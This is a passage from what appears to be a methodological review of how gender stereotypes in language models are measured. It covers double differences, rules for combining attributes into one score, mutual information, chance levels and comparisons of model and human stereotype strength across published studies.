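| Mostly men | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| Mostly women | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

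The difference and the odds ratio indicate that the stereotype is equally strong in both models, but the ratio of the rates makes it look much stronger in the model that favors women. Comparisons of this ratio between models with different defaults are therefore uncertain. The finding about size is less uncertain because the Qwen measurements that subtract the default agree with it.

Estimating the default from the stereotypes themselves can make both sets appear to have an effect when only one does. Suppose the true default is 0.60, the male stereotypes have no effect (0.60) and the female ones have a large effect (0.40). The estimated default would be 0.50, and both sets would appear to lean 0.10 towards their stereotypical gender. Researchers would need sentences without any stereotype to discover that only the female stereotypes had an effect.

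### The same subtraction in children's stories

Masoudian and colleagues published average gap shifts for male and female attributes, so the double difference for StereoBias-Stories takes one subtraction per model. These are the results for stories with one attribute:

| Model | Shift, male attributes | Shift, female attributes | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-70B | +0.144 | −0.225 | 0.369 |
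| GPT-4o | +0.097 | −0.206 | 0.303 |
| R1-32B | +0.070 | −0.127 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.055 | −0.129 | 0.184 |
| R1-7B | +0.063 | +0.029 | 0.034 |

GPT-4o's double difference of 0.303 means that the male share of gendered words was about 15 percentage points higher in stories about male attributes than in stories about female ones. The baseline cancels out, and so does the effect of asking for a story "about humans", because the prompts for both kinds of story included this instruction.

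R1-7B shifted towards men for both kinds of attribute, which looks like a general preference for men rather than a stereotype. But its stories often failed to express the requested attribute, which would weaken any association. When the prompt named two attributes, the double difference for R1-7B was 0.098 − (−0.068) = 0.166, so the model was not free of stereotypes. The published averages for R1-7B and R1-70B also conflict with those models' overall gender gaps. If an error in the baseline caused this conflict, the subtraction removes that error too, but it would not remove an error in only one group of attributes.

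In both model families, the larger models had larger double differences, as in EuroGEST. Five models are too few to establish the trend, but the agreement between two very different methods makes it more credible.

StereoBias-Stories also includes two pairs of near-opposite attributes. The table shows how many stories shifted towards men, based on the agreement scores Masoudian and colleagues published for each attribute.

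| Attribute | GPT-4o | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally suppressed | 89% | 60% |
| Over-emotional | 53% | 49% |
| Difference | +36 points | +11 points |
| Assertiveness | 31% | 44% |
| Indecisive | 62% | 57% |
| Difference | −31 points | −13 points |

GPT-4o's stories show a clear stereotype when "over-emotional" is compared with its opposite, because stories about suppressed emotions were much more likely to shift towards men. The result for "over-emotional" alone suggests no stereotype, since about half of the stories shifted each way. The margin of error for GPT-4o's differences is about 12 points. The unknown chance level does not create the difference between the two attributes, because it is the same for both.

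The result for assertiveness goes against the stereotype. A general preference for one gender cannot explain it, but tone might. The researchers classed assertiveness as positive and indecisiveness as negative, so a model that put women in pleasant stories would produce the same reversal. Tone cannot explain the results for the two emotional attributes, because both are negative. The pair "brave" and "cowardly" has the same weakness as "assertive" and "indecisive", because the male trait is again the pleasant one. A set of opposites should include some pairs in which the male trait is unpleasant, such as "reckless" and "careful".

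The words should also be about equally abstract. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) found in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* that more abstract terms had more masculine associations in all 12 language models they tested. The correlation was weak for single words (about 0.09 on average), so abstractness matters less than tone, but comparing an abstract noun with a concrete description would still add an avoidable error.

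### More women, similar stereotypes

A model can favor women overall and still follow traditional stereotypes, as in the occupation stories that Chen and colleagues collected. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men did in only five. In GPT-4o's stories, the share of men was on average 19 percentage points lower than in American employment figures. Someone who tested for stereotypes by looking for occupations with a male majority would have found few.

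However, the order of the occupations still followed people's ratings of how male each job seems. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement ranged from 0.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.74 for the smallest Gemma 2 model. Adding women to the stories about every occupation might not change the order, so a developer could reverse a model's default without weakening its stereotypes.

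Agreement with the employment figures was lower, but for GPT-4o the difference was small (0.57 against 0.54). The ratings date from 2003 and the employment figures from 2023, so changes in the workforce between those years may explain some of the difference.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the female default comes from training models on human-written examples and people's judgments of answers. They compared the newer models with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before such training was common, and found that 82% of its main characters were men. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also differ in size and training text. Rowe and colleagues compared stereotypes more closely, using versions of several models from before and after training to follow instructions. The later versions were not consistently less stereotyped, and some were more stereotyped.

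### Few female animals, and mostly cats

In stories about talking animals, the default is male, even for GPT-4o, which wrote mostly about women in the occupation stories. *Neutrality Bites*, by Imani Finkley, Yuanxi Li and Melanie Walsh, varied the animal (seven species) and its destination (a farm, kitchen, river or store), and used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

Of the 513 female animals in the 23,800 stories, 53% were cats. Cats were female in roughly 270 of 3,400 stories, compared with 43 for rabbits, 19 for dogs and 8 for bears. Among animals with a gendered pronoun, about 44% of cats were female, compared with less than 1% of dogs. This difference reveals an association between cats and being female. A test that only measured which gender was more common would have missed it, because even cats were male slightly more often than female.

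People had a weaker male default than the models. An earlier survey had asked 1,327 readers of the online magazine The Pudding to continue almost the same story, with the river as the destination. They made 13% of the animals female and 40% male. In the models' river stories, 3% were female and 32% male. The models wrote about proportionally fewer male animals than people did and far fewer female ones, and they used neutral language more often.

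Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies, by using neutral wording to avoid gender bias, have "basically erased female animal characters" (University of Washington, 2026). The researchers could not check this because most of the models are proprietary. But avoiding gender doesn't make a model balanced. Mistral Medium used neutral wording or no pronoun in 72% of its stories, yet when it gave an animal a gender, the gender gap was +0.99. Describing a default preference therefore requires measuring both how often the text specifies a gender and how those cases split between genders.

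Neutral wording can also distort a double difference, because models don't use it equally often for every subject. In the river stories, models left 89% of cats and 36% of dogs without a gender, compared with 53% and 43% in the human survey. If a model avoids gender mainly where it would otherwise have written about a female character, the remaining stories will understate the stereotype. This hardly affects StereoBias-Stories, where only 127 stories had no gendered words. For models that often avoid gender, researchers should report the share of neutral texts for each trait alongside the double difference.

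## Combining attributes into one score

Gap shifts and double differences describe only one attribute or one pair at a time. A researcher has to combine them to measure how closely a model follows the whole reference key, and different rules for combining them can give very different totals for the same stories.

| Rule | What the number means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | Share of all texts that shift in the key's direction | Differences between attributes |
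| Direction count | Share of attributes for which one model leans in the key's direction | How strongly it leans |
| Majority vote | Share of attributes for which most models lean in the key's direction | Strength, and differences between models |
| Correlation with human strengths | Whether stronger human stereotypes go with larger shifts in the text | The average direction and size of the shifts |
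| Unsigned score | How strongly gender and attributes are linked, in either direction | Whether the links follow the stereotypes |

### 60% or 79% from the same stories

Masoudian and colleagues report two totals for StereoBias-Stories. The mean agreement was 60.1%, and the majority of the five models agreed with the key on 19 of the 24 gendered attributes, or 79%. The totals are compatible because the second counts an attribute as a full match even when the shift is slight. If 55% of the stories for every attribute shifted in the key's direction, the mean agreement would be 55% and the second total would be 100%. The 79% therefore doesn't indicate a stronger stereotype than the 60.1%.

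A recount from the published results for each attribute and model gives 19 attributes with a five-model average above 50%. Counting the attributes on which most of the models scored above 50% appears to give 18. The difference is "over-emotional", which averages 51% only because R1-70B scored 68%, while the other four models scored between 46% and 49%. The second count is uncertain because R1-70B's score for "self-sacrificing" rounds to 50%, with two of the other models above 50% and two below. If its exact score was slightly above 50%, the second count is also 19.

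The two story endings are doubtful entries in the key, and only bad endings matched it. Without the two endings, 18 of 22 attributes match the key by averages and 17 of 22 by votes. The mean barely changes, from 59.6% to 59.4% if all attributes have the same weight.

The choice of rule matters more for single models. In the table, an attribute counts as a match if more than half of the model's stories shifted in the key's direction.

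| Model | Published agreement | Equal weight per attribute | Equal weight, no endings | Matches out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 51.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% | 10 |
| R1-32B | 58.3% | 58.7% | 59.2% | 19 |
| R1-70B | 64.5% | 64.2% | 63.9% | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 60.3% | 60.0% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 63.9% | 63.0% | 17 |

GPT-4o has the highest published agreement but matches fewer attributes than R1-32B, whose agreement is more than six points lower, so neither model is simply "more aligned". GPT-4o leaned heavily one way or the other on many attributes, with 95% agreement for "reckless" and 31% for "assertiveness". R1-32B leaned slightly in the expected direction on most attributes.

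### How much evidence 24 attributes provide

If every attribute were a fair coin toss, the probability of 19 or more matches out of 24 would be

(42,504 + 10,626 + 2,024 + 276 + 24 + 1) ÷ 2²⁴ = 0.0033

or about one in 300. The numbers in brackets are the ways to get exactly 19, 20 and so on up to 24 matches. With 18 matches, the probability rises to 0.011.

The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent, but they aren't. Caring, empathetic and supportive people do similar things in a children's story. If a model tends to write about girls when someone comforts a friend, all three attributes will lean towards women, and that one tendency will count as three matches with the key. Across the five models, the scores for these three attributes have correlations of about 0.9 or more. Some of that correlation comes from R1-7B, which scored low on most attributes linked to women.

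Survey researchers correct for this kind of overlap with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluations:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Suppose the 24 attributes form eight groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the 24 attributes provide only as much evidence as 12 independent ones. A result of 79% would then be like 9.5 matches out of 12. The probability of at least nine is 0.07 and of at least ten 0.02. That is still some evidence of agreement, but far weaker than one in 300. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and a researcher would have to estimate it from many more models or attributes.

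The published p-values have a similar problem. Masoudian and colleagues report agreement above 50% with p < 0.01 for every model except R1-7B, using a test that treats each story as independent. GPT-4o wrote almost 3,000 stories about gendered attributes, so if they were independent, its score would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. But stories about the same attribute are related, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the error from clusters of related items. With attributes as the clusters, GPT-4o's average of 63.9% has a margin of about eight points, which gives an interval of 56% to 72%. The interval is still above 50%, but even this margin may be too narrow, because there are only 24 attributes and *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as a standard minimum for the usual formulas.

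The right margin of error depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these 24 attributes, the margin depends on the number of stories. But most readers will take the score as a claim about gender stereotypes in general, and the 24 attributes are a sample of those.

Models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among five models is weaker evidence than five independent votes would be. Masoudian and colleagues describe their vote as a check that the agreement isn't random. If five models were independent and each had a 60% chance of leaning in the right direction, the majority would be right 68% of the time, but shared mistakes reduce that gain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or at 0.60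 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme quantities. In StereoBias-Stories, the attribute scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlate at 0.69, so their votes partly repeat each other, while those of GPT-4o and R1-70B correlate at only 0.28. A vote among models from different developers is therefore more informative than one among several versions of the same model.

### Weights and unequal lists

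An average over stories gives more weight to attributes with more stories. GPT-4o wrote 248 stories with happy endings and 223 with bad ones, but only about 90 to 130 for each of the other gendered attributes, so each type of ending counted about twice as much as each of the other attributes. Its agreement therefore falls from 64.7% to 63.9% when all attributes have the same weight. R1-70B then has the highest score, although the gap between the two models is too small to be meaningful under either weighting.

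Equal weights are a sensible default if the key records only the direction of each human stereotype. If it also records strength, a researcher can give the stronger stereotypes more weight. This makes the total less sensitive to doubtful entries but more dependent on a few attributes. The researcher should choose the weights before seeing the results.

The numbers of male and female attributes matter too. In the extreme example given earlier for GPT-4o, the chance levels of 71.6% for male attributes and 28.4% for female ones average out at 50% only because the key has 12 of each. With 18 male attributes and six female ones, the overall chance level would be

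(18 × 71.6% + 6 × 28.4%) ÷ 24 = 60.8%

A model without stereotypes would then score slightly higher than the five real models. Averaging the male and female attributes separately, then taking the mean of the two averages, fixes this.

Separate results for male and female attributes also show differences that a combined score hides. In StereoBias-Stories, agreement was 63.7% for male attributes and 56.5% for female ones. R1-7B's agreement was 51.3% overall, but 56.9% for male attributes and 45.9% for female ones, which fits its shift towards men for both kinds of attribute. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compared networks of associated words produced by people and by three models. In people, stereotypes about women and about men were almost equally strong. Stereotypes about women were stronger in Mistral and Claude Haiku, and stereotypes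 about men were stronger in Llama 3.

The mix of pleasant and unpleasant attributes can change a total even more. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) measured gender bias in older models that fill in missing words, using only positive traits in its main experiments. When the researchers added an opposite for each trait and reversed the opposite's score, the bias practically disappeared for every trait except resourcefulness. The models were the same in both cases, so a total depends on the list of attributes as well as the model.

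### How opposite results cancel out

A mean agreement of 50% can occur when none of the 24 attributes has an effect, or when 12 agree with the key in 90% of stories and the other 12 in only 10%. In the second case, the model strongly links gender to every attribute, but the matches and mismatches cancel out in the mean.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, found a milder case in real data. They told six models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had them rate the candidate on a personality questionnaire in four languages. They then compared the difference between the ratings of women and men with the difference between women's and men's descriptions of themselves. For emotionality, the Japanese model Syn-Pro was close to the Japanese human figure (0.54 against 0.47 standard deviations), but the parts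 of the scale didn't match:

| Part of emotionality | Syn-Pro | People in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimentality | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Fearfulness | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Anxiety | −0.04 | 0.14 |

The model exaggerated the gender difference in sentimentality, understated the one in fearfulness, and slightly reversed the one in anxiety. These errors cancelled out in the total, so someone who saw only that score would have called the model well calibrated. The human figures are self-descriptions rather than stereotypes, but the same cancellation can occur with any reference.

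### Correlation with human strengths

A researcher whose key records strengths can also calculate the correlation between those strengths and the model's gap shifts. A correlation of 1 means that the shifts rise in a straight line with the human strengths, and −1 that they fall in one. Here are five invented attributes that both people and the model link to men:

| Attribute | Human strength | Model's gap shift |
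|---|---|---|
| Daring | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Stubborn | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Competitive | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Reckless | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Aggressive | +0.50 | +0.10 |

The model matches the key on all five attributes, so its direction count is 100%. But the correlation is −1, because the strongest human stereotype is the model's weakest. If the shifts instead ran from −0.50 for "daring" to −0.10 for "aggressive", the correlation would be +1, even though the model would have every direction wrong.

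When the list includes both male and female attributes, the correlation can be misleadingly high. Suppose the researcher adds five female attributes with the same numbers but negative signs. The correlation within each gender is still −1, but across all ten attributes it is +0.64, because the male attributes are positive in both sets of scores and the female ones are negative in both. A high overall correlation may therefore show only that the model gets the direction of each stereotype right. The researcher has to calculate the correlation separately for each gender to find out whether the model also reproduces the order of strength.

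The correlation also doesn't change if all the model's shifts double, so it cannot reveal exaggeration. Detecting it requires a different measure, such as the slope of a regression line.

### Scores without a sign

Unsigned scores avoid cancellation because they count a link between gender and an attribute whichever way it runs. Stepanova and colleagues recommend one for comparing models and languages, based on mutual information. This is the amount, in bits, that knowing the gender tells one about the attribute. For two genders and two opposite attributes,

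mutual information = ½ × [D(q₁, p) + D(q₂, p)]

D(q, p) = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the stereotyped attribute for each gender and p is their average. If gender makes no difference, q₁ and q₂ are equal and the result is 0. The maximum is 1 bit.

In the mathematics example, Llama-3.1-8B had a double difference of +0.15. If "good at math" and "bad at math" are the only options, the probability of "good" is 0.527 after "Boys" and 0.490 after "Girls", which gives a mutual information of only about 0.001 bits. Values are usually this small, and even probabilities of 45% for one gender and 55% for the other give just 0.007 bits. Mutual information values are useful for comparisons but hard to interpret on their own.

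For small differences, mutual information grows with the square of the double difference. If two stereotypes have double differences of +0.15 and −0.15, the differences average to zero, but each stereotype contributes about 0.001 bits of mutual information. Squaring also gives strong associations extra weight. One attribute with a double difference of 0.6 and three with none would produce about the same average mutual information as four attributes at 0.3.

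A model that reversed every stereotype could have the same mutual information as one that followed them all. Mutual information therefore measures how much gender matters in a model's text, but a researcher still needs a signed score to find out whether the text agrees with the psychological findings.

Unsigned scores also have a chance level above zero. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, tested six models on 12,000 items based on posts from the internet forum Reddit. Each model chose ten times between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical version, and the score for an item was

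score = |stereotypical choices − other choices| ÷ all choices

A seven-to-three split gives 0.4 in either direction. Ten fair coin tosses split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and every other split gives a positive score. Since no split gives a negative score, the average is 63/256, or about 0.246.

For gender in English, the six models averaged 0.247, almost exactly what coin tosses would give, but three scored from 0.29 to 0.35 and three scored below 0.20. A score below chance means that the choices were more evenly split than coin tosses would be. This may happen because a model's answer depends on which option comes first, since Sun varied the order. Sun points out that the score doesn't show which way a model leans.

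The chance level falls as the number of trials rises, roughly as √(2 ÷ (π × trials)), so 100 trials would give about 0.08. Researchers therefore cannot compare unsigned scores based on different numbers of texts without accounting for this. Mutual information has the same problem when a researcher estimates it from story counts. With 200 stories, chance alone adds about 0.004 bits, half as much as a real difference between 45% and 55%. Stepanova and colleagues avoid this error by using the model's probabilities directly.

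### Does agreement grow with model size?

Masoudian and colleagues conclude that agreement with psychological findings increases with model size. In the DeepSeek family, agreement rose from 51.3% to 58.3% to 64.5% as the models got larger, and they report a correlation of 0.98 between agreement and size. GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4o mini (64.7% against 60.5%).

The correlation of 0.98 comes from only three models. If their scores were in random order, they would rise with model size one time in six. If the OpenAI pair also has to be in the expected order, the chance is one in twelve. DeepSeek built the 32B model on Alibaba's Qwen and the 70B model on Meta's Llama, so the last step in the series changes the base model as well as the size.

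The pattern across models also depends on the rule used to combine attributes. If the score is the number of attributes whose direction matches the psychological findings, the three DeepSeek models score 10, 19 and 19, and the two OpenAI models score 17 each. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, agreement rose for 12 attributes, fell for 11 and stayed the same for one. Treating attributes as the unit of analysis, the average difference between these two models is 3.6 points with a margin of error of about six, so it could easily be zero. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take around 100 attributes. The difference from R1-32B to R1-70B is clearer, at 5.5 points with a margin of just under five.

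Another explanation is that larger models follow the instructions better. When readers rated how clearly the stories expressed the requested attribute, R1-7B got 3.0 out of 5, R1-32B 3.5, GPT-4o mini 3.6, GPT-4o 3.8 and R1-70B 3.9. Across the five models, these ratings correlate almost perfectly with the published agreement. Suppose 70% of stories that express an attribute match the key, and 50% of the others do by chance. A model that expresses the attribute in every story would score 70%, and one that expresses it in half of them would score 60%, even though the stereotype is equally strong in both. Five models are too few to settle which explanation is right, but a researcher could test this by scoring only stories that readers or a model judge found to contain the attribute.

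Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether larger models show stronger stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in larger models when they compared sentence probabilities. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) had nine models guess people's gender from their social circumstances, and the smaller versions generally seemed to rely more on stereotypes.

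*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correlation between model size and the strength of gender bias can depend on how the question is posed. The study tested 12 models on five benchmarks. When the models had to choose between two options, such as a woman and a man, all five correlations were positive (0.20 to 0.82) and three were statistically significant. When the models judged one option at a time, only one correlation was significant and two were negative. The measure also ignored the direction of the bias, so a larger bias in larger models does not always mean closer agreement with traditional stereotypes. The highest correlation came from a benchmark about giving people advantages, on which the models favored women.

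The evidence from StereoBias-Stories and the double differences are both consistent with a real increase as models get larger. But they don't establish one, and they provide little evidence about models much larger or newer than these five.

### What to publish beside the total

The most useful addition is a table with one row per attribute, giving the number of texts, the average shift with its sign, and the share of texts that matched the key, separately for each model. Masoudian and colleagues published the matching shares and the story counts, which made the recounts here possible. Choi and colleagues also say that studies should at least report results for the parts of a scale.

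Researchers should report the total with the name of the rule, the weights and the rule's chance level, which they can estimate from the baseline stories. Separate totals for male and female attributes, and for pleasant and unpleasant ones, would show a general preference that the overall total hides. If a direction count and a mean agreement rank the models differently, researchers should report both.

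A researcher can estimate the total's margin of error by repeatedly drawing attributes at random from the list, with all their stories, and recalculating the total each time. Closely related attributes, such as caring and empathetic, should be drawn together as one group. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can resample whole groups and also corrects for the number of comparisons between models. Results for individual attributes need a similar correction, because 24 attributes and five models make 120 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of them would look significant even if no attribute had any effect.

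## Weaker, equal or stronger than human stereotypes

Masoudian and colleagues score agreement only by the direction of each stereotype, so their scores cannot show whether a model's stereotypes are weaker or stronger than people's. Measuring exaggeration requires a key that also records how strong each stereotype is, and results from people and models on the same scale.

### Measuring exaggeration with a slope

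Suppose a survey of people and a test of three models both give gender associations from −1 (women) to +1 (men). The numbers are invented.

| Trait | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Tidy | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Daring | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Reckless | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.70 |

A regression line describes how each model's associations depend on people's:

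model's association = intercept + slope × people's association

Model A has a slope of 1.5, so it exaggerates every human association by half. Model B has a slope of 0.5, so it understates them. Model C has a slope of 1 and an intercept of +0.30, so its stereotypes are as strong as people's, but it also favors men by default. A slope of zero would mean no relation to human stereotypes, and a negative slope would mean the model reverses them.

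Correlations and direction counts don't capture most differences in stereotype strength. The correlation with people is 1 for all three models, and Models A and B both match the key's direction on every trait, although A's associations are three times as large as B's.

In real data the correlation is below 1, and this lowers the slope:

slope = correlation × (spread of the model's associations ÷ spread of people's associations)

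where the spread is the standard deviation across traits. With a correlation of 0.6, a model's associations would have to vary 1.67 times as much as people's to reach a slope of 1. Such a model has larger associations than people do, but many of them are on the wrong traits. Researchers should therefore publish the ratio of the spreads along with the slope.

Errors in the human data also make the fitted line flatter. If 80% of the variation between traits in a survey is real and the rest is sampling error, a true slope of 1.2 will come out at about 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and a model that exaggerates human stereotypes will appear to understate them slightly. A small human sample alone can cause this error.

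### Why word counts and rating scales don't mix

The slope has a clear meaning only if both sets of numbers are in the same units. In Hentschel and colleagues' American data, female raters scored men 0.44 points higher than women for assertiveness on a seven-point scale. In the bedtime stories, words for assertiveness were 19% more common for sons. Nobody knows what percentage difference in word use corresponds to one point on a rating scale, so we can't tell which difference is larger.

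Dividing each difference by its standard deviation removes the units but doesn't make the human and model results comparable. Ratings vary because people disagree, while generated letters or stories vary because the program draws words at random and each text contains only a few relevant ones. Longer texts contain more relevant words, so the share of agentic words varies less between texts, and the same average difference gives a larger standardized difference. A researcher could therefore make a model look more stereotyped than people by asking it for longer letters.

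A fair comparison gives people and models the same task, wording and answer options, and scores both the same way. The animal stories in *Neutrality Bites* nearly meet this standard. People and models continued almost the same sentence, but people also read a cover story about "predictive tendencies" so that they would not think about gender.

Even this comparison has no single answer. The models wrote far fewer female animals than people did, but a larger share of them were cats. Cats made up about 19% of the female animals in people's stories, close to their 15% share of all the stories. In the models' stories, they made up 53% of the female animals but 14% of the total. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), the models used "they" for a single animal only twice in 23,800 stories, while people did so about 3% of the time.

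### Stronger stereotypes in forced choices

In a 2026 article in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck assessed warmth and competence in ratings, stories and images from ChatGPT models. Lee reports in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* that the output reproduced stereotypical gender differences, and that these were larger than in human-generated content. Lee's summary supports the claim that ChatGPT exaggerates gender stereotypes, but it gives no effect sizes and doesn't show whether the exaggeration was equal across ratings, stories and images.

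Dai, Ma and Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes*, examine a single trait, empathy, in more detail. They recruited 307 Chinese and 319 Western adults and tested six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and Baidu's ERNIE-Bot. They gave the participants and models the same 12 descriptions of a person, such as someone who feels sad on seeing others cry, and asked whether the person was more likely a man or a woman. Each model answered 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. On average, the models chose "woman" 91% of the time, compared with 55% for the human participants.

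Those averages hide large differences between kinds of empathy. The percentages below follow from the published regression coefficients, to within a point or two. (One coefficient has a plus sign in print but must be negative, since the models would otherwise have chosen "woman" more than 100% of the time.)

| Chose "woman" | Western adults | Models in English | Chinese adults | Models in Chinese |
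|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing others' emotions | 76% | 99% | 58% | 95% |
| Paying attention to others' feelings | 46% | 96% | 49% | 84% |
| Comforting or helping | 48% | 91% | 52% | 79% |

For two of the three kinds, people split about evenly, so the models showed a stereotype that the participants as a group did not show, rather than exaggerating a shared one. The even split is surprising, because most Americans in recent polls consider women more communal. People who answer 12 such questions in a row may deliberately alternate between "man" and "woman" to avoid looking prejudiced, in which case the human figures are too low.

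The table also shows why a slope should be reported with its intercept. A line through the three pairs of results in English has a slope of only about 0.2, because the models' results were all close to 100% and had little room to vary. Nearly all of the difference between models and people is in the intercept. That difference could come from a stereotype about empathy in general or from a default preference for women, which many chat models have in other tasks. The experiment cannot separate the two because all 12 descriptions concern empathic behavior. A matching set of descriptions of indifferent people would make it possible to separate them with a double difference.

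Forced choices can also make a slight association look much stronger. If a model assigns "woman" a 60% probability and always picks the more probable gender, it will answer "woman" 100% of the time. The human figure combines the answers of hundreds of people who lean in different directions. So 91% against 55% shows that the models answered more uniformly, but not that their associations contain a larger difference between women and men.

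A second experiment by Dai and colleagues shows how much the prompt can change this figure. The same models chose "woman" 91% of the time when told to answer as a woman and 67% when told to answer as a man. That 24-point difference is two thirds as large as the original difference between models and people.

In a third experiment, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat ranked 16 degree subjects for students who either stated their gender or didn't. In English, the odds of a higher ranking for subjects that demand much empathy, such as nursing and psychology, were 0.29 times as high for a male student as for one of unspecified gender. They were 1.19 times as high for a female student, so the models steered men away from these subjects more than they steered women towards them. In Chinese, the effect was larger for women (2.70) than for men (0.52). The experiment shows that the stereotype carries over into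 the models' advice, but it doesn't show whether human advisers would give less stereotyped advice, because no people ranked the subjects.

### Weaker stereotypes in word associations and ratings

Free association gave the opposite result. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* used an existing collection in which people gave the first three words that came to mind for about 12,000 cue words, such as "dog". Each cue appeared 100 times. Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku had done the same task with the same cues and number of repetitions.

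The researchers built one network of words for people and one for each model by linking each cue to its responses. They then "activated" a word such as "woman" and calculated how much of the activation reached a trait such as "gentle" through the links. They repeated this for five pairs of gender words and 50 traits, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. All four networks followed the stereotypes overall, people's most strongly and Mistral's least. There were exceptions for single traits. For example, Claude Haiku's network linked "courageous" more closely to "female" than to "male".

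"Most strongly" here means that the traits followed the stereotype most consistently in people's associations, which does not imply that the differences were largest there. The researchers calculated their effect sizes with a test that ranks the differences between female and male words, so doubling every difference would not change the effect size.

The human network was also denser, with an average of 26 links per word compared with 8 in Claude Haiku's. Fewer links mean fewer routes from a gender word to a trait, which might make a model's associations more erratic. But this can't explain the whole result, because Mistral had 20 links per word and weaker stereotypes than Claude Haiku. The general approach also doesn't always make people look more biased. On a related measure of how positive the associations were, people showed less bias between religions than the models did.

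Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, made a larger and more recent comparison using rating scales. They collected 316 descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", and asked 304 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to say each one of a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Each participant rated a given description for only one gender, so that nobody compared the genders directly. People associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more with one gender than with the others.

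Sixteen models then answered the same question. The correlation with people's average ratings was highest for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.669) and lowest for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B (0.173). For women, the models typically agreed with the human average about as well as a single human rater did. Agreement was lower for men.

The models also gave more ratings between 3 and 5 and fewer of 6 or 7 than people did, which can make a stereotype weaker. For example, if people rate a description 6 for women and 2 for men, and a model rates it 5 and 3, both link the description to women, but the model's difference is half as large. If Claude Opus 4.6's ratings varied no more between descriptions than people's average ratings did, its slope would be at most about 0.67.

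But the compression may be smaller than it looks. Some of the spread in people's ratings comes from raters disagreeing about the same description, and averaging their ratings removes that disagreement. Regressing the models' ratings on people's averages, separately for women, for men and for the difference between the two, would show how large the compression is. The results concern bodies and faces, so models might still exaggerate stereotypes about character.

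In this study, direction and strength can change separately. For several open models, the researchers tested both the base version, trained only to continue text, and the version trained further to follow instructions. The further training generally brought the ratings closer to people's but did not consistently raise the correlation, which reflects how similarly models and people order the descriptions.

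### Stereotypes beyond warmth and competence

Most comparisons cover traits related to warmth or competence, but people's stereotypes include many other things. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social groups, defined by gender, race, occupation and other categories. They used dictionaries to sort the answers into dimensions. Warmth and competence covered about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. Adding other dimensions, including appearance, emotion, health, social status, occupation, and political and religious beliefs, raised coverage to 88% to 94%.

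The taxonomy separates how often people mention a quality when describing a group from how they rate the group on it. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent, but when they describe them freely, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. A comparison that relies on ratings alone could therefore miss a stereotype that affects what a model writes.

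The models closely matched people in how often they mentioned each dimension (correlations of 0.94 to 0.96), but much less closely in where they placed the groups, on average, on each dimension (0.56 to 0.60). With only eight dimensions, the weaker correlations are not clearly different from zero. On morality, for example, people's descriptions averaged −0.09 on a scale from −1 (immoral) to +1 (moral), compared with +0.30 for ChatGPT and +0.45 for Mixtral. Llama 3, tested in a version without chatbot training, averaged −0.14, which was close to people's average.

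These averages combine all 87 groups, so they don't measure the strength of gender stereotypes, but they suggest which traits a comparison should include. Appearance is an obvious one, since the belief that women are beautiful was among the strongest stereotypes in the 30-language test by Rowe and colleagues. A model could match people closely on warmth and competence and still exaggerate how much women's looks matter.

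### Reversed stereotypes in earlier GPT models

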